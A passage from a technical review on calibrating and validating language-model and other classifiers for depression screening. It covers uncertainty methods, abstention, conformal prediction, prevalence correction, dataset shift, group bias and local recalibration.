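| Agreement between differently worded prompts | 52.0% | 0.694 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 76.7% | 0.584 |

This comparison is less impressive because the other methods had low accuracy. With one of the six models, token probabilities gave the right category only 5.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing randomly among the seven options, so the model had probably failed to follow the multiple-choice format.

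M-SMC also ranks its errors better than token probabilities do, by a factor of about three after adjusting for accuracy. Sharma and colleagues report an advantage of about 30-fold over the alternatives, using a measure of ranking quality that they say removes the effect of accuracy. The measure removes only part of that effect, because random ranking would score about 0.04 at M-SMC's 96% accuracy and about 0.36 at the 46% accuracy of token probabilities (lower is better). M-SMC scored 0.0037, about 9% of its random score, and token probabilities scored 0.110, about 31% of theirs.

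The simple temperature-scaled embedding classifier described earlier is a fairer comparison for M-SMC than token probabilities are. It had a slightly lower ECE than M-SMC and was better at detecting its own errors, with an AUC of 0.950 against 0.922 on the same cases with Mistral 7B. M-SMC's advantage over token probabilities therefore doesn't extend to a calibrated embedding classifier. A faster version of the Bayesian method, called ABI, was more accurate after temperature scaling (98.3% against 96.4%) and had a better Brier score (0.031 against 0.054). The difference in accuracy amounts to about ten errors in about 535 test cases.

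M-SMC's two remaining advantages are that it needs no labelled calibration cases and that it accepts a prior. Sharma and colleagues tested the prior on the mouth conditions by giving a wrong diagnosis a prior probability of 71%. The average probability of the right diagnosis still rose from 14% to 94%, and accuracy was 97%. The text must have raised the odds of the right diagnosis about 100-fold. Few interviews would give such strong evidence for or against depression, so a wrong prior would do more damage in screening.

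M-SMC can't separate ambiguous from unfamiliar patients, because it produces only one probability per diagnosis. A related method, D-SMC, can separate them because it infers a distribution over those probabilities. But D-SMC is much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.195 on the case reports compared with 0.032 for M-SMC. Since D-SMC was 95.8% accurate, it was mostly underconfident. It also takes 15 to 25 seconds per patient. ABI approximates D-SMC in a fraction of a second, but its ECE was 0.278 before temperature scaling.

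The most serious weakness is that the language model may write unrealistic descriptions of patients. Every M-SMC error on the mouth conditions was a cancer misclassified as a mucocele, a harmless cyst, and the wrong answer received an average probability of 89%. A clinic that reviewed only the uncertain cases would have missed all of these cancers. Similarly, a model asked to describe depressed people might write textbook cases who talk about sadness, and M-SMC could then give a very low probability of depression to a depressed patient who talks only about back pain.

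### Handing uncertain cases to a person

A classifier that abstains gives no answer when its uncertainty exceeds a limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk as its average loss on those cases. If every mistake counts as 1, the selective risk is the error rate. A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the classifier answers more cases. The curve should rise, because the classifier answers the cases it is surest about first, but it is flat if the classifier's uncertainty is unrelated to its errors.

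Two points on each curve from Sharma and colleagues' symptom descriptions, with one of the weaker models, show the difference:

| Source of the uncertainty | Error rate, all cases | Error rate, most certain 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cases (M-SMC) | 21% | 13% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 49% | 40% |
| Token probabilities | 63% | 59% |

Among 100 patients, M-SMC would make 21 errors if it answered every case, and about 10 if it answered 80 and passed the other 20 to a clinician. It would have got just over half of those 20 wrong.

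*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses held-out cases to choose the limit. It picks the highest limit that keeps the error rate among answered cases at or below a target.

Abstention is less useful in screening than these curves suggest, because patients on whom the classifier abstains get a human assessment, just like those it refers. With a 10% referral threshold, abstaining on everyone with a risk near 50% would change nothing, because the clinic would assess them anyway. Abstention can find missed cases only among people the classifier would have cleared. A study of screening should therefore report how many of those people the classifier abstains on and how many of that group turn out to be ill.

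Wu and colleagues tried a simple form of abstention on depression interviews. When they accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 83.1%. They don't report how many of the 47 people remained, so the threshold could have excluded most of them.

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test in mental health. It compares 17 measures of uncertainty, using a Russian BERT-type model fine-tuned on five small datasets. In the table, a score of 1 means that the model abstains on its errors first, and 0 means that it does no better than abstaining at random. The scores cover abstention on up to half of the cases.

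| Text | People | Model's own probability | Monte Carlo dropout | Best of 17 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, some by people with diagnosed depression | 557 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Social-media posts (depression) | 224 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Letters to a friend (anxiety) | 202 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Descriptions of a picture (anxiety) | 190 | −0.29 | −0.28 | 0.11 |
| Comments on the pandemic (anxiety) | 413 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

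Abstention clearly worked only on the essays. For the picture descriptions, the model's own probability was misleading, because the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The last column is too favourable, since the best measure for each dataset was chosen after the results were known. Even with that advantage, the 0.24 for social-media posts has a standard deviation of 0.20 across five training runs.

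Dropout did help Vazhentsev and colleagues predict deaths in hospital, where it scored 0.48 against 0.38 for the model's own probability. That dataset had 34,692 patients, so the small mental-health datasets may be part of the problem. The study didn't test large language models.

Measures of uncertainty will not catch errors that the model makes confidently, so someone has to look for these separately. In *DepressLLM*, two clinical psychiatrists reviewed the model's high-confidence mistakes by hand.

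### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a depression classifier, the set can be "depressed", "not depressed" or both. A set with both labels means that the model can't rule out either. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* explains this for a yes-or-no outcome in lung cancer.

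A researcher takes N labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on and scores each as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. For a target of 1 − α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This rule appears in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026). A new patient's set includes every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

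With 99 cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with a 10% risk gets "not depressed", one with a 90% risk gets "depressed", and one with a 30% risk gets both. With fewer than nine cases, the required score doesn't exist, so everyone gets both labels.

The exact guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

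The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the labelled cases and the new patient are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population. But the 90% is an average over people, and may not hold for a particular patient or kind of patient. For example, at a prevalence of 10%, even the earlier model that labelled everyone "not depressed" would meet a 90% target.

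*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes fixing this by calculating a separate cut-off for each label from the cases with that label. The guarantee then applies to depressed people as a group. A clinic that referred everyone whose set included "depressed" would find at least 90% of depressed patients on average. The guarantee doesn't limit how many healthy people the clinic would also refer, and with a weak model it would refer nearly everyone.

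The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the researcher might have drawn, whereas a clinic usually calibrates once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured the effect of calibrating once on images of colon tissue. With 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, 19% of the calibrations produced prediction sets that contained the right label less than 85% of the time. With 200 cases, this shortfall disappeared.

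Depression benchmarks are closer to the smaller number. The development portion of DAIC-WOZ has 12 depressed people. With a 90% target, the cut-off would be the highest of their 12 scores, and about one in seven calibration sets of this size would give a cut-off that covers fewer than 85% of depressed people in the long run.

The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease, with the target that their prediction sets contain the right label for 90% of patients. Four of the five models met this target on patients from the original dataset. On a different hospital dataset, the sets contained the right label for only 21% to 25% of patients.

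## Do the probabilities hold for new patients, clinics and groups?

A calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated in a clinic where depression is rarer, or where patients describe it or staff define it differently. If only the prevalence differs, the clinic can correct the probabilities with a short formula. Correcting for the other changes requires labelled local cases.

### Correcting for prevalence

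A stated risk combines how common the condition was in the sample with how strongly the person's words point towards it. Bayes' rule replaces the sample's prevalence with the clinic's:

new odds = stated odds × (clinic's prevalence odds / sample's prevalence odds)

Suppose 34% of the sample was depressed, as in the DAIC-WOZ development interviews, but only 10% of the clinic's patients are. The odds of depression are 0.34/0.66, or 0.515, in the sample and 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, in the clinic. A stated risk of 60% has odds of 1.5. Adjusting for the clinic's lower prevalence gives odds of 1.5 × 0.111/0.515, or 0.32, which is a risk of 24%.

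| Stated risk (34% depressed) | Corrected risk (10% depressed) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 34% | 10% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |

A clinic with a 10% referral threshold should therefore refer people whose predicted risk is above 34%. Without the correction, it would also refer people whose real risk is just above 2%.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates that even the best possible classifier needs this correction. The need often arises because researchers recruit extra cases, according to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021). For example, about half of the sample recruited for *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026) reported a diagnosis of depression or anxiety. If a risk model trained on such a sample predicted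 a 60% risk, the corrected risk would be 14% at a prevalence of 10%.

The formula doesn't remove errors already in the classifier's probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error keeps its size in log-odds but can grow or shrink as a probability. If the model above outputs 90% when the right figure for the sample is 80%, the correction gives 66% when the right figure for the clinic is 46%. Researchers should therefore recalibrate on data like the original sample before adjusting for prevalence.

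A clinic that doesn't know its prevalence can estimate it from unlabelled patients. The usual method, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects each patient's risk for it, takes the average corrected risk as the next guess, and repeats. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives everyone in the sample with 34% prevalence a risk of either 60% or 20%. In the clinic with 10% prevalence, about a quarter of patients would get 60%, and the average stated risk would be 30%. Correcting for a prevalence of 30% lowers the average to 27%, and further rounds bring it down to 10%.

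With 1,000 patients, that estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Diagnostic interviews with 100 randomly chosen patients would give an estimate with a standard error of 3.0 points, which would still be valid if the clinic's patients expressed depression differently from those in the sample.

A prompted language model has no known training prevalence to put in the formula. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) instead used the model's average prediction on unlabelled examples. They tested this on five public, non-clinical datasets with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. Under simulated changes in prevalence, EM lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 on hate speech, where the ECE was 28 points before any change in prevalence. EM had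 no clear effect on the other three datasets. Recalibration with labelled examples helped far more than EM.

### Four kinds of change

The prevalence formula assumes that depressed people in the clinic talk like depressed people in the sample, and that the same is true of people who aren't depressed. This assumption fails if the depressed people in the sample came from a psychiatric hospital and those in the clinic have milder depression. It also fails if the people without depression in the sample were healthy young volunteers and those in the clinic have chronic pain and sleep badly.

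Researchers call any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels "dataset shift". *Shift Happens* (2021) separates a change in prevalence from changes in the mix of inputs and in how inputs relate to labels. For a clinic, it is more useful to ask what has changed in practice:

| What changed | Correction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Multiply the odds | The local prevalence, for example from 100 random diagnostic interviews |
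| How people express distress | Refit the slope and intercept, or retrain if the ranking is poor | Local texts and labels, with at least 100 cases |
| The questionnaire, cut-off or diagnosis | Relabel, then refit | Stored questionnaire scores, or new diagnostic interviews |
| The language model | Rerun stored texts, then refit | Labelled texts the clinic already has |

Changing the interview questions can change how much distress people express. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, compared parts of the same person's interview in E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ. Their text model's probability of depression was on average 42 percentage points higher for passages that mentioned many symptoms than for those that mentioned few. A clinic that spends more of its interview on sleep and mood could therefore get much higher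 probabilities for the same patients.

Ishikawa and Duke also applied a Chinese text classifier to 62 consultations and scored it against three labels, each set by a different cut-off on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression. The reported F1 scores match a classifier that called all 62 people "not depressed", with 53, 27 and 12 of them above the successive cut-offs. If that is what happened, the share of positives fell from 85% to 19% for the same patients and classifier output, so no single set of probabilities could be calibrated to all three labels.

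The prevalence formula can't reliably correct for a new label, because a new label changes who counts as depressed as well as how many people do. A clinic that has stored the questionnaire totals can apply a new cut-off to them and refit. If the label changes from a questionnaire result to a diagnosis, the clinic has to interview people.

A vendor can update the language model even when the patients stay the same. The clinic can detect an update by rerunning a fixed set of stored transcripts, but it first needs to know how much the probabilities vary without one. Iqbal and colleagues ran Jev four times on the same 500 examples from each dataset, and the reported version number never changed. The top label was the same for at least 96% of examples, but the full set of probabilities was identical for only 19% to 87%, depending on the dataset. Some probabilities differed by up to 29 percentage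 points between runs, while the ECE varied by at most 0.012. The average change over many transcripts is therefore a better sign of an update than a large change in one.

If an update shifts the probabilities, the clinic can run the updated model on its stored cases and refit the correction to the new outputs. It can reuse the existing diagnoses, provided its patients haven't changed too. It should ask the vendor to keep the old version available until it has refitted the correction.

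### Tests on people from elsewhere

Few studies check calibration on a new population. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, found 29 external validations. Of these, 28 reported a C index (equivalent to the AUC), but only nine reported any measure of calibration.

Language models that read interviews can fail even to rank people reliably in new datasets. The Chinese classifier in Ishikawa and Duke's audit had an F1 of about 0.95 on its original dataset. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second set of Chinese interviews, with 36 people, and between 0.42 and 0.56 on the 62 consultations. On the English-language E-DAIC, its F1 is what a classifier would get by calling all 275 people depressed, when only 86 were. Recalibration could correct that excess of positives, but with an AUC of 0.58, the resulting probabilities would do little to help a clinic distinguish depressed people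 from others.

A prompted model did better in the same audit. Ishikawa and Duke had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, read each E-DAIC interview and write a probability of depression. It ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.825, but the best cut-off was only about 15%. Of the 166 people scored below it, 28 (17%) were depressed. The cut-off varied slightly between rounds but never exceeded 17%, so the average stated probability in this group was almost certainly too low. Platt scaling would probably help, because the ranking was good.

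*DepressLLM* also ranked people about as well on new data. Its developers fine-tuned it on spoken memories from a group in which 15% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The AUC at that cut-off was 0.84 on held-out people from the same study, 0.83 on 265 people who recorded their daily moods, and 0.88 on DAIC-WOZ. But AUC doesn't measure whether the probabilities stayed accurate. In DAIC-WOZ, 30% of people screened positive, so even if symptoms looked the same in both groups, a probability of 30% that was correct in the original group should have been 51% there.

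The model also appears to have been overconfident on people from its own study. Confidence here is the difference between the probabilities of the two labels, so a confidence of 0.95 means the chosen label had a probability of 97.5%. Among about 85 held-out people at or above that level, 92.9% of the labels were right. About six were therefore wrong, when calibrated probabilities would lead us to expect about two errors at most.

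Studies of questionnaire and register data report more complete calibration figures. In *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) trained random forests to predict whether students scored 10 or more on a depression or anxiety questionnaire from their answers about sleep, phone use, body image and social support. They developed the models at one university and tested them unchanged on 1,468 students in Shanghai.

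| Outcome | Test | Intercept | Slope | Actual risk implied by a stated 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | internal | −0.891 | 1.119 | 8% |
| Depression | external | −0.668 | 1.401 | 7% |
| Anxiety | internal | −0.961 | 1.129 | 7% |
| Anxiety | external | −1.227 | 1.102 | 6% |

The last column assumes that each intercept and slope come from the same regression. The models overstated risk even in cross-validation at the original university, so moving to Shanghai can't explain most of the error. The prevalence correction would have raised the depression risks further, because depression was slightly more common in Shanghai (10.1% against 9.3%). The external AUCs were about 0.81, but the Brier score for depression was barely better than that from giving every student the prevalence (0.090 against 0.091), and for anxiety it was worse (0.063 against 0.051). Mao and colleagues conclude that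 the models can rank students but that the individual risks aren't validated, and they recommend considering local recalibration.

The probabilities carried over better in a much larger study of suicide within a year. Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026), in *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, built logistic regressions from Swedish registers and tested them in Finland. For 52,117 Finnish patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, the calibration intercept was −0.165, meaning about 15% fewer people died by suicide than the model predicted. The researchers corrected this by changing only the model's intercept. For 30,444 patients with bipolar disorder, they found no clear overall error and left the model unchanged. Before correction, the average calibration error in the schizophrenia group was only 0.13 percentage points, but that is almost a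 fifth of the group's average risk of 0.7%.

Calibration can also change over time in the same place. *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports that a model for depressive symptoms in people with lung disease was well calibrated in internal validation but not in later patients. In contrast, *A multisource clinical deep learning model for early identification of mental disorders* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs of 0.031 to 0.067 for five diagnoses among 1,272 later patients at the same hospital. That model used clinical histories and a symptom questionnaire, without a language model. Over half of the patients in its development group had at least one of the diagnoses, so its probabilities would need correction before being used to screen the general population.

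### Calibration within groups

A pooled calibration plot can look perfect when predicted risks are too high in one group and too low in another, as in the earlier example of men and women. Errors in a small group can also be hard to see in pooled results, even when no opposite errors offset them. If a tenth of patients speak another language and the model overstates risk by 15 points only for them, the overall average is off by just 1.5 points.

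Separate plots for each sex, ethnic group, age band and language can reveal such errors. If a group's risks are all too high or too low on the logit scale, a separate intercept will correct them. If the model's scores carry less information about one group, that group also needs a lower slope.

Results on Facebook posts suggest that a correction fitted mostly on one group can give inaccurate probabilities for another. *Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024) reprints correlations from a study by Rai and colleagues. Scores from a model trained on White users' language correlated with depression at 0.39 in White users and 0.13 in Black users. If the scores and the depression measure each had the same spread in both groups, a given difference in score would correspond to about a third as much difference in depression among Black users as among White users. A correction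 fitted mostly on White users would therefore give Black users risks that were too extreme.

Training on Black users' posts didn't solve the problem, since the correlation in Black users was again 0.13. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that the public setting may be the cause, because people who face prejudice may keep their distress for private conversations. If so, the gap could be smaller in a confidential interview.

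### Equal calibration against equal error rates

When a condition is more common in one group than in another, a classifier that is equally well calibrated for both will usually have different error rates in the two. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and a model gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 10%, with both figures correct in each group. The clinic refers everyone with a 60% risk.

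| | Group A (30% depressed) | Group B (15% depressed) |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% | 400 | 100 |
| Depressed people referred | 240 of 300 (80%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Healthy people referred | 160 of 700 (23%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |
| Referrals who are depressed | 60% | 60% |

A 60% risk means the same thing in both groups, yet the clinic misses 20% of depressed people in group A and 60% in group B. The conflict follows from how the rates are related:

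false positive rate = prevalence odds × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same sensitivity above zero but different prevalences, their false positive rates must differ unless every referral is correct.

To find 80% of the depressed people in group B, the clinic would have to refer another 600 people whose risk is 10%, while not referring people in group A with the same risk. If missed cases are equally harmful in both groups, and so are needless assessments, applying the same threshold to both groups' calibrated risks gives the better result. The gap in missed cases is still a reason to look for information that identifies depression better in group B, and to check the labels. If people in group B underreport symptoms on the questionnaire, their true prevalence is higher than 15%, and a model calibrated to that questionnaire will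 understate their risk.

### Evidence of bias in mental-health models

Most studies of bias compare error rates, which can differ between groups even when calibration is equal. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared GPT-4o-mini with a fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa on DAIC-WOZ. With one labelled example in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected 81% of depressed women and 74% of depressed men. The gap for Mental-RoBERTa was 14 points. When the prompt contained one example, telling GPT-4o-mini to treat people equally reduced the gender gap, but neither the prompt's wording nor extra examples reliably reduced differences between ethnic groups.

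Before any bias correction, Mental-RoBERTa's detection rates for Hispanic and White participants differed by 71 percentage points. But only three Hispanic participants counted as depressed, so one person changes the Hispanic rate by 33 points. Some labels may also be wrong. Junias and colleagues count 42 depressed people among 186, whereas Lin counts 57 among 189. The training and development portions alone contain 42 depressed people, so Junias and colleagues may have treated everyone in the test portion as healthy.

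*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, on short recordings in English, Spanish and Dutch. Accuracy varied more with age than with gender and was generally highest in English. Each balanced experiment used 208 recordings, about 31 of them for testing, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

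Suicide attempts are even harder to study by group. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that some models detected none of the attempts by Black patients. Only one Black patient had an attempt under one of its two test outcomes, and 12 did under the other.

Bleuze, Fort and colleagues reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*. Some issue of bias or clinical usefulness came up in most of the studies, but fairness between groups came up in only five. Larger samples from underrepresented groups would help more than another comparison on DAIC-WOZ.

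### Recalibrating and monitoring locally

With few local cases, a clinic should change only the intercept. The standard error of the intercept is roughly 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of patients and p is the prevalence. The table shows how precisely this fixes a risk of 10% in a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed:

| Labelled patients | Cases | 95% interval for a corrected risk of 10% |
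|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 7% to 14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% |

The thrombosis simulations showed that refitting the slope takes more data. Several hundred cases would be safer, with some held back to test the result. Fitting a separate intercept for a group takes 25 to 100 cases from that group. A correction from elsewhere isn't necessarily better than none. In the Reddit study, the temperature for outside posts reversed the original correction.

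Retraining may take fewer labels than it once did. In Iqbal and colleagues' tests, a small open model fine-tuned with at most 2,500 examples had a higher F1 score than Jev on every dataset, though only marginally on one. The tests used ordinary text tasks and did not compare calibration.

A clinic also has to assess some of the patients the classifier cleared, or it won't learn how many cases it misses. Suppose it refers 200 of 1,000 patients and interviews a random 80 of the other 800. If two of the 80 are depressed, the best estimate is 20 missed cases, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 70. When recalibrating, the clinic should count each of these 80 people ten times, because each represents ten cleared patients.

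Monitoring then compares the observed number of cases with the number expected from the stated risks. With 100 expected cases, chance alone moves the ratio of observed to expected cases between about 0.8 and 1.2, so a clinic can detect errors larger than about 20%. With 25 expected cases, the range is about 0.6 to 1.4. If a clinic checks every month and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a well-calibrated classifier has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so frequent checks need stricter limits.

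When a model predicts later outcomes such as suicide attempts, successful care can make even a good model's risk estimates look too high, because fewer high-risk patients attempt suicide after receiving help. If the clinic recalibrated the model to those outcomes, the model would give similar patients lower estimates in future, and the clinic might then withhold the care that protected the earlier patients. The clinic should record who received help and consider whether treatment explains the difference before lowering the estimates.
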